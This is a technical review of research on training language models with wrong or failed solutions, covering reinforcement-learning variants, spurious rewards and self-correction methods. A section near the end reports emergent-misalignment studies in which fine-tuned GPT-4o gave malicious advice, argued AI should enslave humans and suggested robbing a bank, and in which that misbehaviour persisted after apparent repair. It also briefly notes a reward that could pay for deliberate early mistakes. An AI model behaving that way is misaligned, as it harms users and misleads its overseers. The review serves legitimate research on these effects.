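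The choice of pass@16 favours NOPO. With one attempt per problem on CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% and NOPO 26.9%, hardly more than the untrained model's 25.0%. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. With 512 attempts per problem on CodeContests, NOPO solved 67.0% and GRPO 48.5%. NOPO therefore suits a developer who can generate many programs and has a good way to pick one, so it is less useful if good checks are scarce.

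These models were also evaluated on the same problems they trained on, although training did not use the hidden tests. The transfer results are more convincing. Before training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 23.7% at pass@16 on three other programming sets. It averaged 29.5% after training with NOPO and 23.3% after training with GRPO.

It is less clear that NOPO does better because it treats accepted samples as unreliable. In Zhu's experiments, wrong-only training also beat GRPO at pass@16 on MATH, with ordinary answer checking. If false acceptances were the main problem for GRPO, NOPO's lead should be largest where most accepted samples are wrong. But its largest lead, 6.7 points, came on CodeContests, where only a fifth of accepted samples were wrong. A run with fully reliable marks would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues report none. The group factor does seem to matter, since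 removing it on Qwen3-8B lowered the average from 52.1% to 49.4%, close to GRPO's 48.3%.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics tend to have the opposite weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, while the TinyV team found that well over a third of the answers rejected on Big-Math were also correct. On problems like those, a method that learns only from rejected answers would be using the less reliable marks. Imitating accepted solutions looks safer, though no study here tests that directly.

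### Failed solutions that earn a reward

Accurate scores can also mislead training when they rate some wrong answers higher than others. In GRPO, if four wrong answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the average is −1.75, so the last one gets a positive advantage of 0.75 before scaling. Training then makes that wrong answer more likely.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this while training Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions is correct. The reward was 1 for a confident correct judgement, 0.5 for a hesitant one, −1 for a tie or a mild error and −2 for a confident error. In one batch early in a GRPO run, 18% of the samples were failures that received a positive advantage.

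Their remedy changes the baseline from the group's mean to

$$b = \max\big(R_{\min},\ \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

where R<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score that counts as correct, here 0. In the example all four samples would now get negative advantages, −2 for three of them and −1 for the other. Once the group's average is above zero, the method works like GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

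The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. A model trained to judge code averaged 65.5% on code with CoRPO and 67.1% with GRPO. On mathematics, which it hadn't trained on, it averaged 61.7% with CoRPO and 60.2% with GRPO. After training on mathematics instead, CoRPO was 1.5 points behind GRPO on mathematics and 0.2 points ahead on code. Garg and colleagues present this as better generalisation, though only the transfer from code to mathematics shows much improvement.

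Rewarding the least bad failure is sometimes reasonable. LENS deliberately favours the less confident wrong answers in a group, and a graded score that measured real progress could lead a model towards its first success. The danger is a score that doesn't measure progress. CoRPO's threshold guards against this, but it also penalises every sample in an all-wrong group.

### Rewarding wrong answers on purpose

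In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model could improve even when the marks were useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only what earned the reward. The model started at 49.4% on 500 MATH problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
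| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third row, the team kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only solutions that gave that answer, so correct solutions earned nothing. The result barely carried over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong-answer rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. On that test, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

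One explanation is that training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, though nothing ran the code, and it was right in 60.9% of these and 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the useless rewards, the share with code was around 90% or higher. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But this tendency can't be the full explanation, because rewarding wrong answers improved results on MATH just as much when solutions with Python could earn no reward.

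Rewarding wrong answers may also give the model some real information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right one, so the rewarded solutions contain a lot of sound reasoning.

Marks assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so their rewards and penalties should cancel out. Clipping can upset this balance. Once a token's probability drifts below 0.8 or above 1.2 times its original value, clipping ignores updates that would push it further out and keeps those that bring it back. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02. It can only cross the lower limit, where the remaining updates raise its probability, so it tends to become more likely. Random marks thus strengthen whatever the model already prefers. In runs without clipping, accuracy went up or down by chance. Shao and colleagues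 left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model already preferred the answer it remembered. They showed models the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a newer test, so it had very probably seen many of the MATH problems in pretraining.

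The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewarding accuracy improved the Qwen model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems, and rewarding errors quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence for memorization, but the accuracy reward was graded by closeness to the true value, so this test differed from the MATH experiment in its reward as well as its problems.

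The Qwen model does much worse on MATH when questions are in the model's official chat format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement during training only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without that format.

These explanations can all be true at once, since clipping would strengthen a remembered answer as readily as a habit of writing code. Contamination alone seems too narrow an explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's output is.

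### What this means for results on Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, as did most of the experiments on wrong answers described above. For Qwen models, a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that a training method works. In Zhu's experiments, training only on wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 12.5 points. Rewarding answers at random produced a larger gain in Shao's experiments, although Shao's model started from a lower score.

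Comparisons between two methods on the same Qwen model are more reliable, because both methods start with the same learned behavior and any memorized problems. But if the model has memorized many of the MATH problems, some of the variety that wrong-only training preserves at pass@256 may come from memorized solutions. Memorization is less likely to explain wrong-only training's lead over GRPO on AIME 2025, but that lead was one problem.

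Results on other model families therefore deserve more weight than their size suggests. LENS and PrefixRL both improved Llama models, whereas wrong-only training reportedly made a Llama model worse. NOPO's experiments have so far used only Qwen3 models, in which Wu's team found signs of memorisation similar to those in Qwen2.5.

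## Imitating wrong solutions

Most of the methods so far make wrong solutions less likely, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on them makes them more likely. When Di and colleagues fine-tuned three models this way after GRPO, all three got slightly worse. But two other studies found that training on wrong solutions can improve a model, sometimes more than training on correct ones.

### Compared with human-written solutions

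In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solutions: human-written, model-written with the right final answer, and model-written with a wrong final answer. In most experiments, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters wrote the model solutions. It attempted each training problem 64 times. For each problem with both correct and wrong attempts, the researchers picked one of each at random. The table shows the best test accuracy (%) in each set-up. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks. Countdown, a number puzzle, has no human-written solutions.

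| Task | Student | Human-written | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
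| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong solutions gave better results than training on human-written ones in seven of nine comparisons. Both exceptions involve Qwen, which could already solve most of these mathematics problems. Training on wrong solutions never beat training on correct solutions from the same source by more than two points, and often trailed by much more.

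The human-written solutions were a weak baseline. After training on them, Gemma scored 17% on MATH and Llama 19%, the same as the untrained models scored with four worked examples in the prompt. Gemma's two-point gain from training on wrong solutions instead seems real, since over five training runs it averaged 18.3% with wrong solutions and 16.2% with human-written ones. Llama's gain is doubtful, because the averages that the paper also reports are higher for human-written solutions (17%) than for wrong ones (15%).

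On Countdown, correct solutions helped far more than wrong ones. The researchers kept only wrong attempts that followed the puzzle's rules. One attempt to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 ended in 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. This attempt shows the model how to write an answer that uses each number once, but not how to reach the target.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons why wrong solutions can help. One is that model-written text is closer to the student's writing than human-written text is, which resembles Setlur's explanation for the value of self-written correct solutions. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human-written MATH solutions, compared with 0.58 on wrong model-written solutions and 0.57 on correct ones.

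To test this, they had the large Gemma model rewrite the human solutions in its own words while keeping the steps. Training on the rewritten versions raised MATH accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. For the 9B model, this was better than training on either wrong solutions (32%) or correct ones (34%) written by the large model.

The rewriting clearly helped, but closeness to the model's own writing may not be the reason. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the published example, the rewriting also added the closing sentence that the prompt requires for a final answer, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish in the required form.

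Gemma-2-2B reached only 15% when trained on its own wrong solutions, less than with human-written solutions and four points less than with the large model's wrong solutions. This suggests that closeness is not the main factor, since a student's own solutions should be the closest to what it would write. The large model's wrong solutions probably contain better mathematics.

### Sound steps in wrong solutions

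The other proposed reason is that wrong solutions contain many valid steps. Chandra and colleagues read 20 wrong and 20 correct solutions from two models. Thirteen of the wrong ones had only minor problems, while six of the correct ones had faulty reasoning.

One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The answer is 9. In a wrong solution, the model divided the problem into the right three cases, but counted six ways to choose two subjects from three, when there are only three ways, and got 15. In a "correct" solution, it counted a single case three times and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by luck.

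The next test made the reasoning worse on purpose. The researchers asked the large model for solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one of these, the number of lemons needed for four gallons of lemonade depends on a square root and a cube root. They then replaced a growing share of the correct MATH solutions with these flawed ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture:

| Share of flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
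|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Every mixture had a starting loss between 0.55 and 0.59, so all were about equally close to the model's own writing, yet accuracy varied by 15 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that content matters, and it limits how much of the variation closeness can explain. Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19% accuracy, about the same as the mixture with a quarter flawed.

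Chandra and colleagues describe the result at 25% as tolerance of errors, because the model still did slightly better than with human-written solutions. But it scored five points lower than with correct solutions from the same writer. Chandra and colleagues also suggest that valid steps in wrong solutions may help explain why Qwen improved when Shao's team rewarded wrong answers.

A later experiment makes it less certain that models learn by following the written steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on reasoning swapped between unrelated grade-school problems. The models never wrote a valid chain of steps, but they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. The paper cautions that they may still have done useful reasoning internally. Chandra and colleagues measured final-answer accuracy, which can't show whether a student learned the sound steps or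 something else.

### Better results outside the training subject

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, compared training on correct and wrong solutions, and also tested the fine-tuned models on other subjects. Qwen3-8B wrote long solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, about 3,700 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU, and fine-tuned five models for 20 passes through the data.

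Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent, first after training on correct solutions and then after training on wrong ones:

| Student | Trained on maths, tested on maths | Trained on maths, tested on general reasoning | Trained on MMLU, tested on general reasoning | Trained on MMLU, tested on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 / 37.2 | 41.5 / 52.4 | 54.4 / 52.1 | 35.4 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 / 53.5 | 51.4 / 66.2 | 65.0 / 62.2 | 50.4 / 54.1 |
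| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 / 63.8 | 65.9 / 75.8 | 75.2 / 71.0 | 61.5 / 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 / 74.1 | 71.3 / 81.2 | 77.4 / 72.4 | 65.8 / 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 / 20.5 | 36.7 / 51.1 | 50.0 / 52.2 | 9.7 / 14.0 |

Students trained on wrong solutions often scored lower in the training subject than those trained on correct ones. In other subjects, every student scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on wrong mathematics solutions than on correct ones. The lead on mathematics from wrong MMLU solutions was much smaller, about two points on average and zero for the two largest students. Some of that lead is noise, since 2.5 of Qwen2.5-3B's three points come from four extra problems solved on AMC, which has only 40.

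Tian and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the wrong solutions, which they argue makes them harder to memorise. A language model sorted the wrong solutions into nine broad kinds of error. Loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions than on correct ones, which the researchers interpret as protection against overfitting. Models trained on wrong solutions also spread their probability over more tokens and wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often, which suggests that they considered more alternatives.

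The overfitting explanation doesn't fit the scores well. If training on correct mathematics solutions caused overfitting, scores in other subjects should fall as training continued. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, instead rose from 26.6% before training to 30.3% after five passes through the correct solutions and 32.7% after twenty. It dropped only once between checkpoints, by less than half a point. Training on wrong solutions raised the score to 53.7%.

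The format of the answers may explain part of that gap. Untrained Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The score must therefore depend heavily on whether the model finishes its answer in a format the checker can read. The correct and wrong solutions may have taught this skill to different degrees.

### Were the wrong solutions wrong?

Many of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been right. The language model that sorted the errors classified 2,599 of the 3,660 cases (71%) as evaluation errors, in which the reference answer was incorrect or the checker misread a correct answer. For MMLU, it classified 2,024 of 8,697 cases (23%) this way.

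If those labels are accurate, the 10-to-15-point gains come from training on mostly correct solutions. The mathematics result would then show that discarding rejected solutions can be wasteful, partly because the checker rejects good ones. The MMLU set is a better test of training on real mistakes, and its benefits outside the training subject were small.

The researchers' own method, GLOW, uses both kinds of solutions. After each pass through the data, it measures how much the loss on each solution fell, a quantity Δ, and gives the solution the weight

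$$w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big)$$

With α = 1 and β = 12, for example, a solution whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. Training therefore focuses on solutions the model is slow to learn.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture, GLOW raised the mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics from 52.7% to 55.2%, and its general average from 65.6% to 67.3%. GLOW also gave GRPO a better starting point, with MMLU accuracy after GRPO at 76.5% instead of 72.8%. But GLOW never uses whether the checker marked a solution right or wrong. It gives wrong solutions more weight early in training because the model learns them slowly, so the gains don't show that the errors themselves are useful.

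### Difficulty, number and length

In each study, the same model wrote the correct and wrong solutions, but the two sets still differed in other ways. A model's wrong solutions are mainly to problems that are hard for it. Chandra's model made 64 attempts at each GSM8K problem and produced at least one wrong solution to only 594 problems. The researchers compared these wrong solutions with 594 correct ones drawn at random from a much larger set, so the wrong ones probably covered harder problems. That could explain why training on the wrong solutions led to scores one or two points higher than training on the correct ones.

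The sets also differ in size on MATH, with 7,500 human-written, 6,076 wrong and 5,809 correct solutions. This put the wrong solutions at a slight disadvantage to the human-written ones. MBPP gives the fairest comparison, because the human-written and wrong programs cover the same 354 tasks. Models trained on the wrong programs scored 3 to 17 points higher there than models trained on the human-written ones, but training on correct programs, most of them for the same tasks, gave even higher scores.

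Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions but do not report matching them by problem or difficulty. They removed solutions longer than 8,192 tokens but did not match the lengths of the rest. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that, under several training methods, Qwen3-8B's incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. Qwen3-8B also generated Tian's data, so the wrong set may have contained more text, including errors followed by corrections, which teach a model something different from uncorrected errors.

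*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) cites one study in which longer reasoning helped regardless of its quality, and another in which errors accumulated when the reasoning was too long. A cleaner experiment would compare correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, with similar lengths and their correctness carefully checked.

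### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning, so errors it learns by imitation matter less if reinforcement learning removes them. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested whether it does, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K. A program inserted one of six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, into human-written solutions and carried the mistake through to the end. The researchers varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions and whether the final answer was right, which gave 361 set-ups, including one with no corrupted solutions.

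Fine-tuning alone gave a pass@2 of 43.6% with clean data and 13.8% on average when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, both groups reached about 60%. The worst set-up was 43.6 points below the clean one before GRPO and 1.8 points below afterwards.

Before GRPO, training on sound reasoning with a wrong final answer did the most damage, and training on faulty reasoning with the right answer did the least. The final answer apparently strongly influenced what this small model learned.

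The fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model how to lay out a solution. After fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples of nonsense arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model scored 69.3% following GRPO. It scored 60.7% when it started from the full set of human-written solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, but this is weak evidence for the value of wrong ones, because larger sets of correct sums led to scores as high as 69.8%.

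The recovery depended on GRPO with reliable reference answers to the whole GSM8K training set, and might not happen with a poor checker. The errors were simple, and a program had inserted them. The study measured whether accuracy recovered, not whether each kind of error disappeared.

### Deliberately wrong answers

Imitating wrong solutions may harm a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user, also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

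Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, slightly more with the subtle ones, while training on the correct answers caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

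Misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, although for code, three quarters of the answers had to be wrong. It also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers.

The OpenAI team traced the effect to features inside the model that correspond to kinds of characters. The most important one is active on quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up their other habits.

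Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in all nine open models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of twelve models. In their runs, it appeared after the model had almost finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it.

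Further training may also repair a model less completely than it appears to. The OpenAI team almost eliminated the misbehaviour with about 120 examples of secure code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model later trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard test and still misbehaved on some questions when the prompt resembled its original coding data.

The OpenAI team's wrong answers came from a model that had been told to be wrong, and they present false claims as helpful advice. The mathematics example, for instance, falsely claims that an optimisation method always finds the best solution. Failed attempts at reasoning, by contrast, come from a model that was trying to answer correctly. Ordinary assistants already produce such text, so training on it should be less likely to make the model take on a malicious character. The original study supports this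 idea, since adding a harmless motive for the insecure code, such as teaching security, prevented the misalignment.

None of these studies tested the idea on failed attempts at reasoning. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of incorrect data for GPT-4o from 10% to 90%, but its data covered coding, finance, health and law. Chandra and Tian measured how well their models reasoned, but not how they behaved outside reasoning tasks. Chandra's fully flawed solutions are the closest match to OpenAI's data, because the writer was instructed to make every step wrong and not to mention it. Researchers could test whether intent makes the difference by putting the OpenAI team's 44 test questions to models trained on those solutions and to models trained on ordinary failures.

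## Training models to repair their mistakes

Fine-tuning on an uncorrected error teaches a model to write that error. Most methods in this section leave the error in the training text or the prompt, but train the model on what should come next.

### Errors followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues ran the cleanest test in *Physics of Language Models* (August 2024). They trained models from scratch on word problems generated by a program. Each sentence of a solution computes one quantity, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on. The program inserted such false starts at random, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. For Alice's apples, the text might read, "Apples left: go back. Apples after buying: 3 + 2 = 5. Apples left: 5 − 1 = 4."

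Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a model that saw more errors saw fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. These are the results on problems that needed 23:

| Chance of a false start at each step | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |

The models rarely copied the errors. A model trained with false starts at 20% of steps went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. One reason is that errors are more varied than correct steps. Suppose half of the steps begin with an error, and a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones. Each right continuation then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours likely text still writes a right one. Leaving the errors out of the loss, so that the model never trained on producing them,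 did not consistently help.

Detecting an error was much easier than fixing it. In models trained only on error-free text, a simple probe of the hidden states predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Yet having the model rewrite each step the probe flagged raised its accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Ye and colleagues also tried to add the skill after pretraining with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to frozen weights. With LoRA, training on text with false starts at 20% of steps gave accuracies between 63% and 79%. Updating all the weights on as much text again gave 88%. They concluded that models should learn from corrections during pretraining.

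Realistic errors may not be necessary. Using a quantity from later in the same solution as a false start, whether or not it was really too early for that quantity, gave 90% to 91% accuracy at moderate rates of false starts. Accuracy fell to 61% at a rate of 50%.

These problems have only one kind of error, and the correction always follows immediately. In a real solution, a model may correct a mistake many lines later, or revise a step that was right. The study supports training on corrections, but the best error rate for ordinary mathematics could therefore be quite different.

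### Why stored corrections fail

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model two attempts at each problem. After the first, a fixed prompt said that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution, without revealing whether the answer was wrong. They tested several kinds of training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, including their own method, SCoRe. The figures are percentages of 500 MATH problems:

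| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
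| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the model spoiled more answers than it fixed when it revised its work. Fine-tuning on successful corrections didn't help, perhaps because every example showed an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that should stay the same made the model change too little. In the fifth row, no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the second attempt didn't affect accuracy.

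Stored corrections also go out of date. They show how to fix the original model's errors, but the fine-tuned model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts and worse at correcting its own. The same happened with Gemini 1.0 Pro on programs. Fine-tuning on pairs did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs, at 59.8% against 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

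### A reward for improvement

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the mismatch, but the model can still learn to repeat itself. On the training problems, getting the answer right first and copying it earns as much as fixing a wrong one. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

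1. Reward only the second attempt, and use a strong penalty to keep the first attempts close to the original model's. The model can then earn more only by revising better.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus to the second.

With r₁ and r₂ as the checker's marks for the two attempts, the bonus is

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where α is preferably above 1. With α = 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −2 for spoiling a right one. Over both attempts, wrong-then-right earns 3 and right-then-right only 2, so in principle the model could profit from starting with a deliberate mistake. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

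The abstract reports that self-correction on MATH improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points on the second attempt to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to fix.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single attempt reached 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe, which used twice as many answers. In a fairer comparison, where both methods produced 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, and using half of the solutions for revisions raised it by 10.5%. The gain was larger for programs. SCoRe's accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

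### Small models and planted errors

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) returned to fine-tuning but collected new corrections in every round. Each round samples first answers and revisions, then fine-tunes the model on the revisions that turn a wrong answer into a right one. The experiments used 500 factual questions for training and 500 for testing. The method worked best when the first answers came from the latest model rather than a frozen copy, which is consistent with the mismatch that SCoRe was designed to avoid.

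In the best round, the accuracy of Phi3-mini's first answers rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, and its revised answers reached 39.4% at best. Qwen2.5-1.5B's first answers rose from 21.2% to 24.4%, and its revised ones reached 23.2%. So the models hardly learned to revise, but their first answers improved even though the loss covered only the revisions. The training may have taught the models some facts or a better way to phrase an answer, since an answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text.

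Another approach is to plant mistakes deliberately. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to continue solutions to MATH problems after an opening that contained one planted error. Only the final answer counted. On clean problems, both this training and ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 31% to 41%. On problems with a flawed opening, accuracy was 20% before training, 24% after the new training and 19% after ordinary GRPO.

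Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the lead is five problems and the error bars overlap. Training on reasoning errors seemed to help more than training on calculation errors (23% against 21%), but the difference is two problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed openings for the test, and a model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes than another model's.

### A teacher that has seen the failure

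A model can also act as its own teacher, an idea that dates back to at least 2022. In 2026 several groups applied it to failed attempts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced one of the main versions, SDPO:

1. The model attempts a problem, and the checker returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test.
2. A copy of the model reads the problem, the feedback and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that solution.
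3. The copy doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Training moves the model, which sees only the problem, towards those probabilities.

Writing f for what the copy sees, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

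The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and no gradient passes through the teacher. Unlike in GRPO, each possible token gets its own advantage, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. In one example, a model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher gives a higher probability to a different token at only a few points in the original answer.

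This can solve a problem that defeats a plain penalty. Take the earlier case in which the model, at the second sign in sample 5, is torn between two errors, and suppose that the feedback makes the teacher favour subtraction. These are the changes in the logits for a step size of 1:

| Token | Model | Teacher | Change from penalising "+" | Change from SDPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + (written) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.250 | −0.030 |
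| × (also wrong) | 0.49 | 0.20 | +0.245 | −0.020 |
| − (right) | 0.01 | 0.60 | +0.005 | +0.050 |

Training on the teacher's probabilities makes both wrong signs less likely and raises the probability of the right one ten times as much as the penalty does. This depends on the teacher assigning a high probability to subtraction, the correct operation.

Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But the training and test problems were the same, apart from some hidden test cases. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems into separate halves and trained three models. On the unseen half, GRPO raised accuracy by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

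The model trained with SDPO had learned to solve its training problems, since those programs also passed most of the hidden tests, but little of what it learned carried over to new problems. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one of four science subjects also lowered its average accuracy in the other areas tested by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Later methods therefore need to be tested on problems the model has not trained on.

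### Predicting mistakes before starting

In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (SRD), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the teacher to train the model to predict its own mistakes. In earlier methods, the teacher had always corrected the solution itself. In SRD, the model reads a task and writes down the mistakes it is likely to make. The teacher, again a copy of the model, scores that prediction after seeing the finished attempt, the correct answer and, where there is one, a note on the error. The loss is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's and the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of the two. Training adds this loss to GRPO's with a weight of 0.01. The trained model doesn't have to write predictions when it solves a problem.

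The table shows average accuracy in per cent for two Qwen3.5 models that can use tools:

| Tasks | 4B, GRPO | 4B, with SRD | 9B, GRPO | 9B, with SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.2 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 36.9 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Search | 48.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 67.8 | 71.0 | 77.1 | 78.3 |

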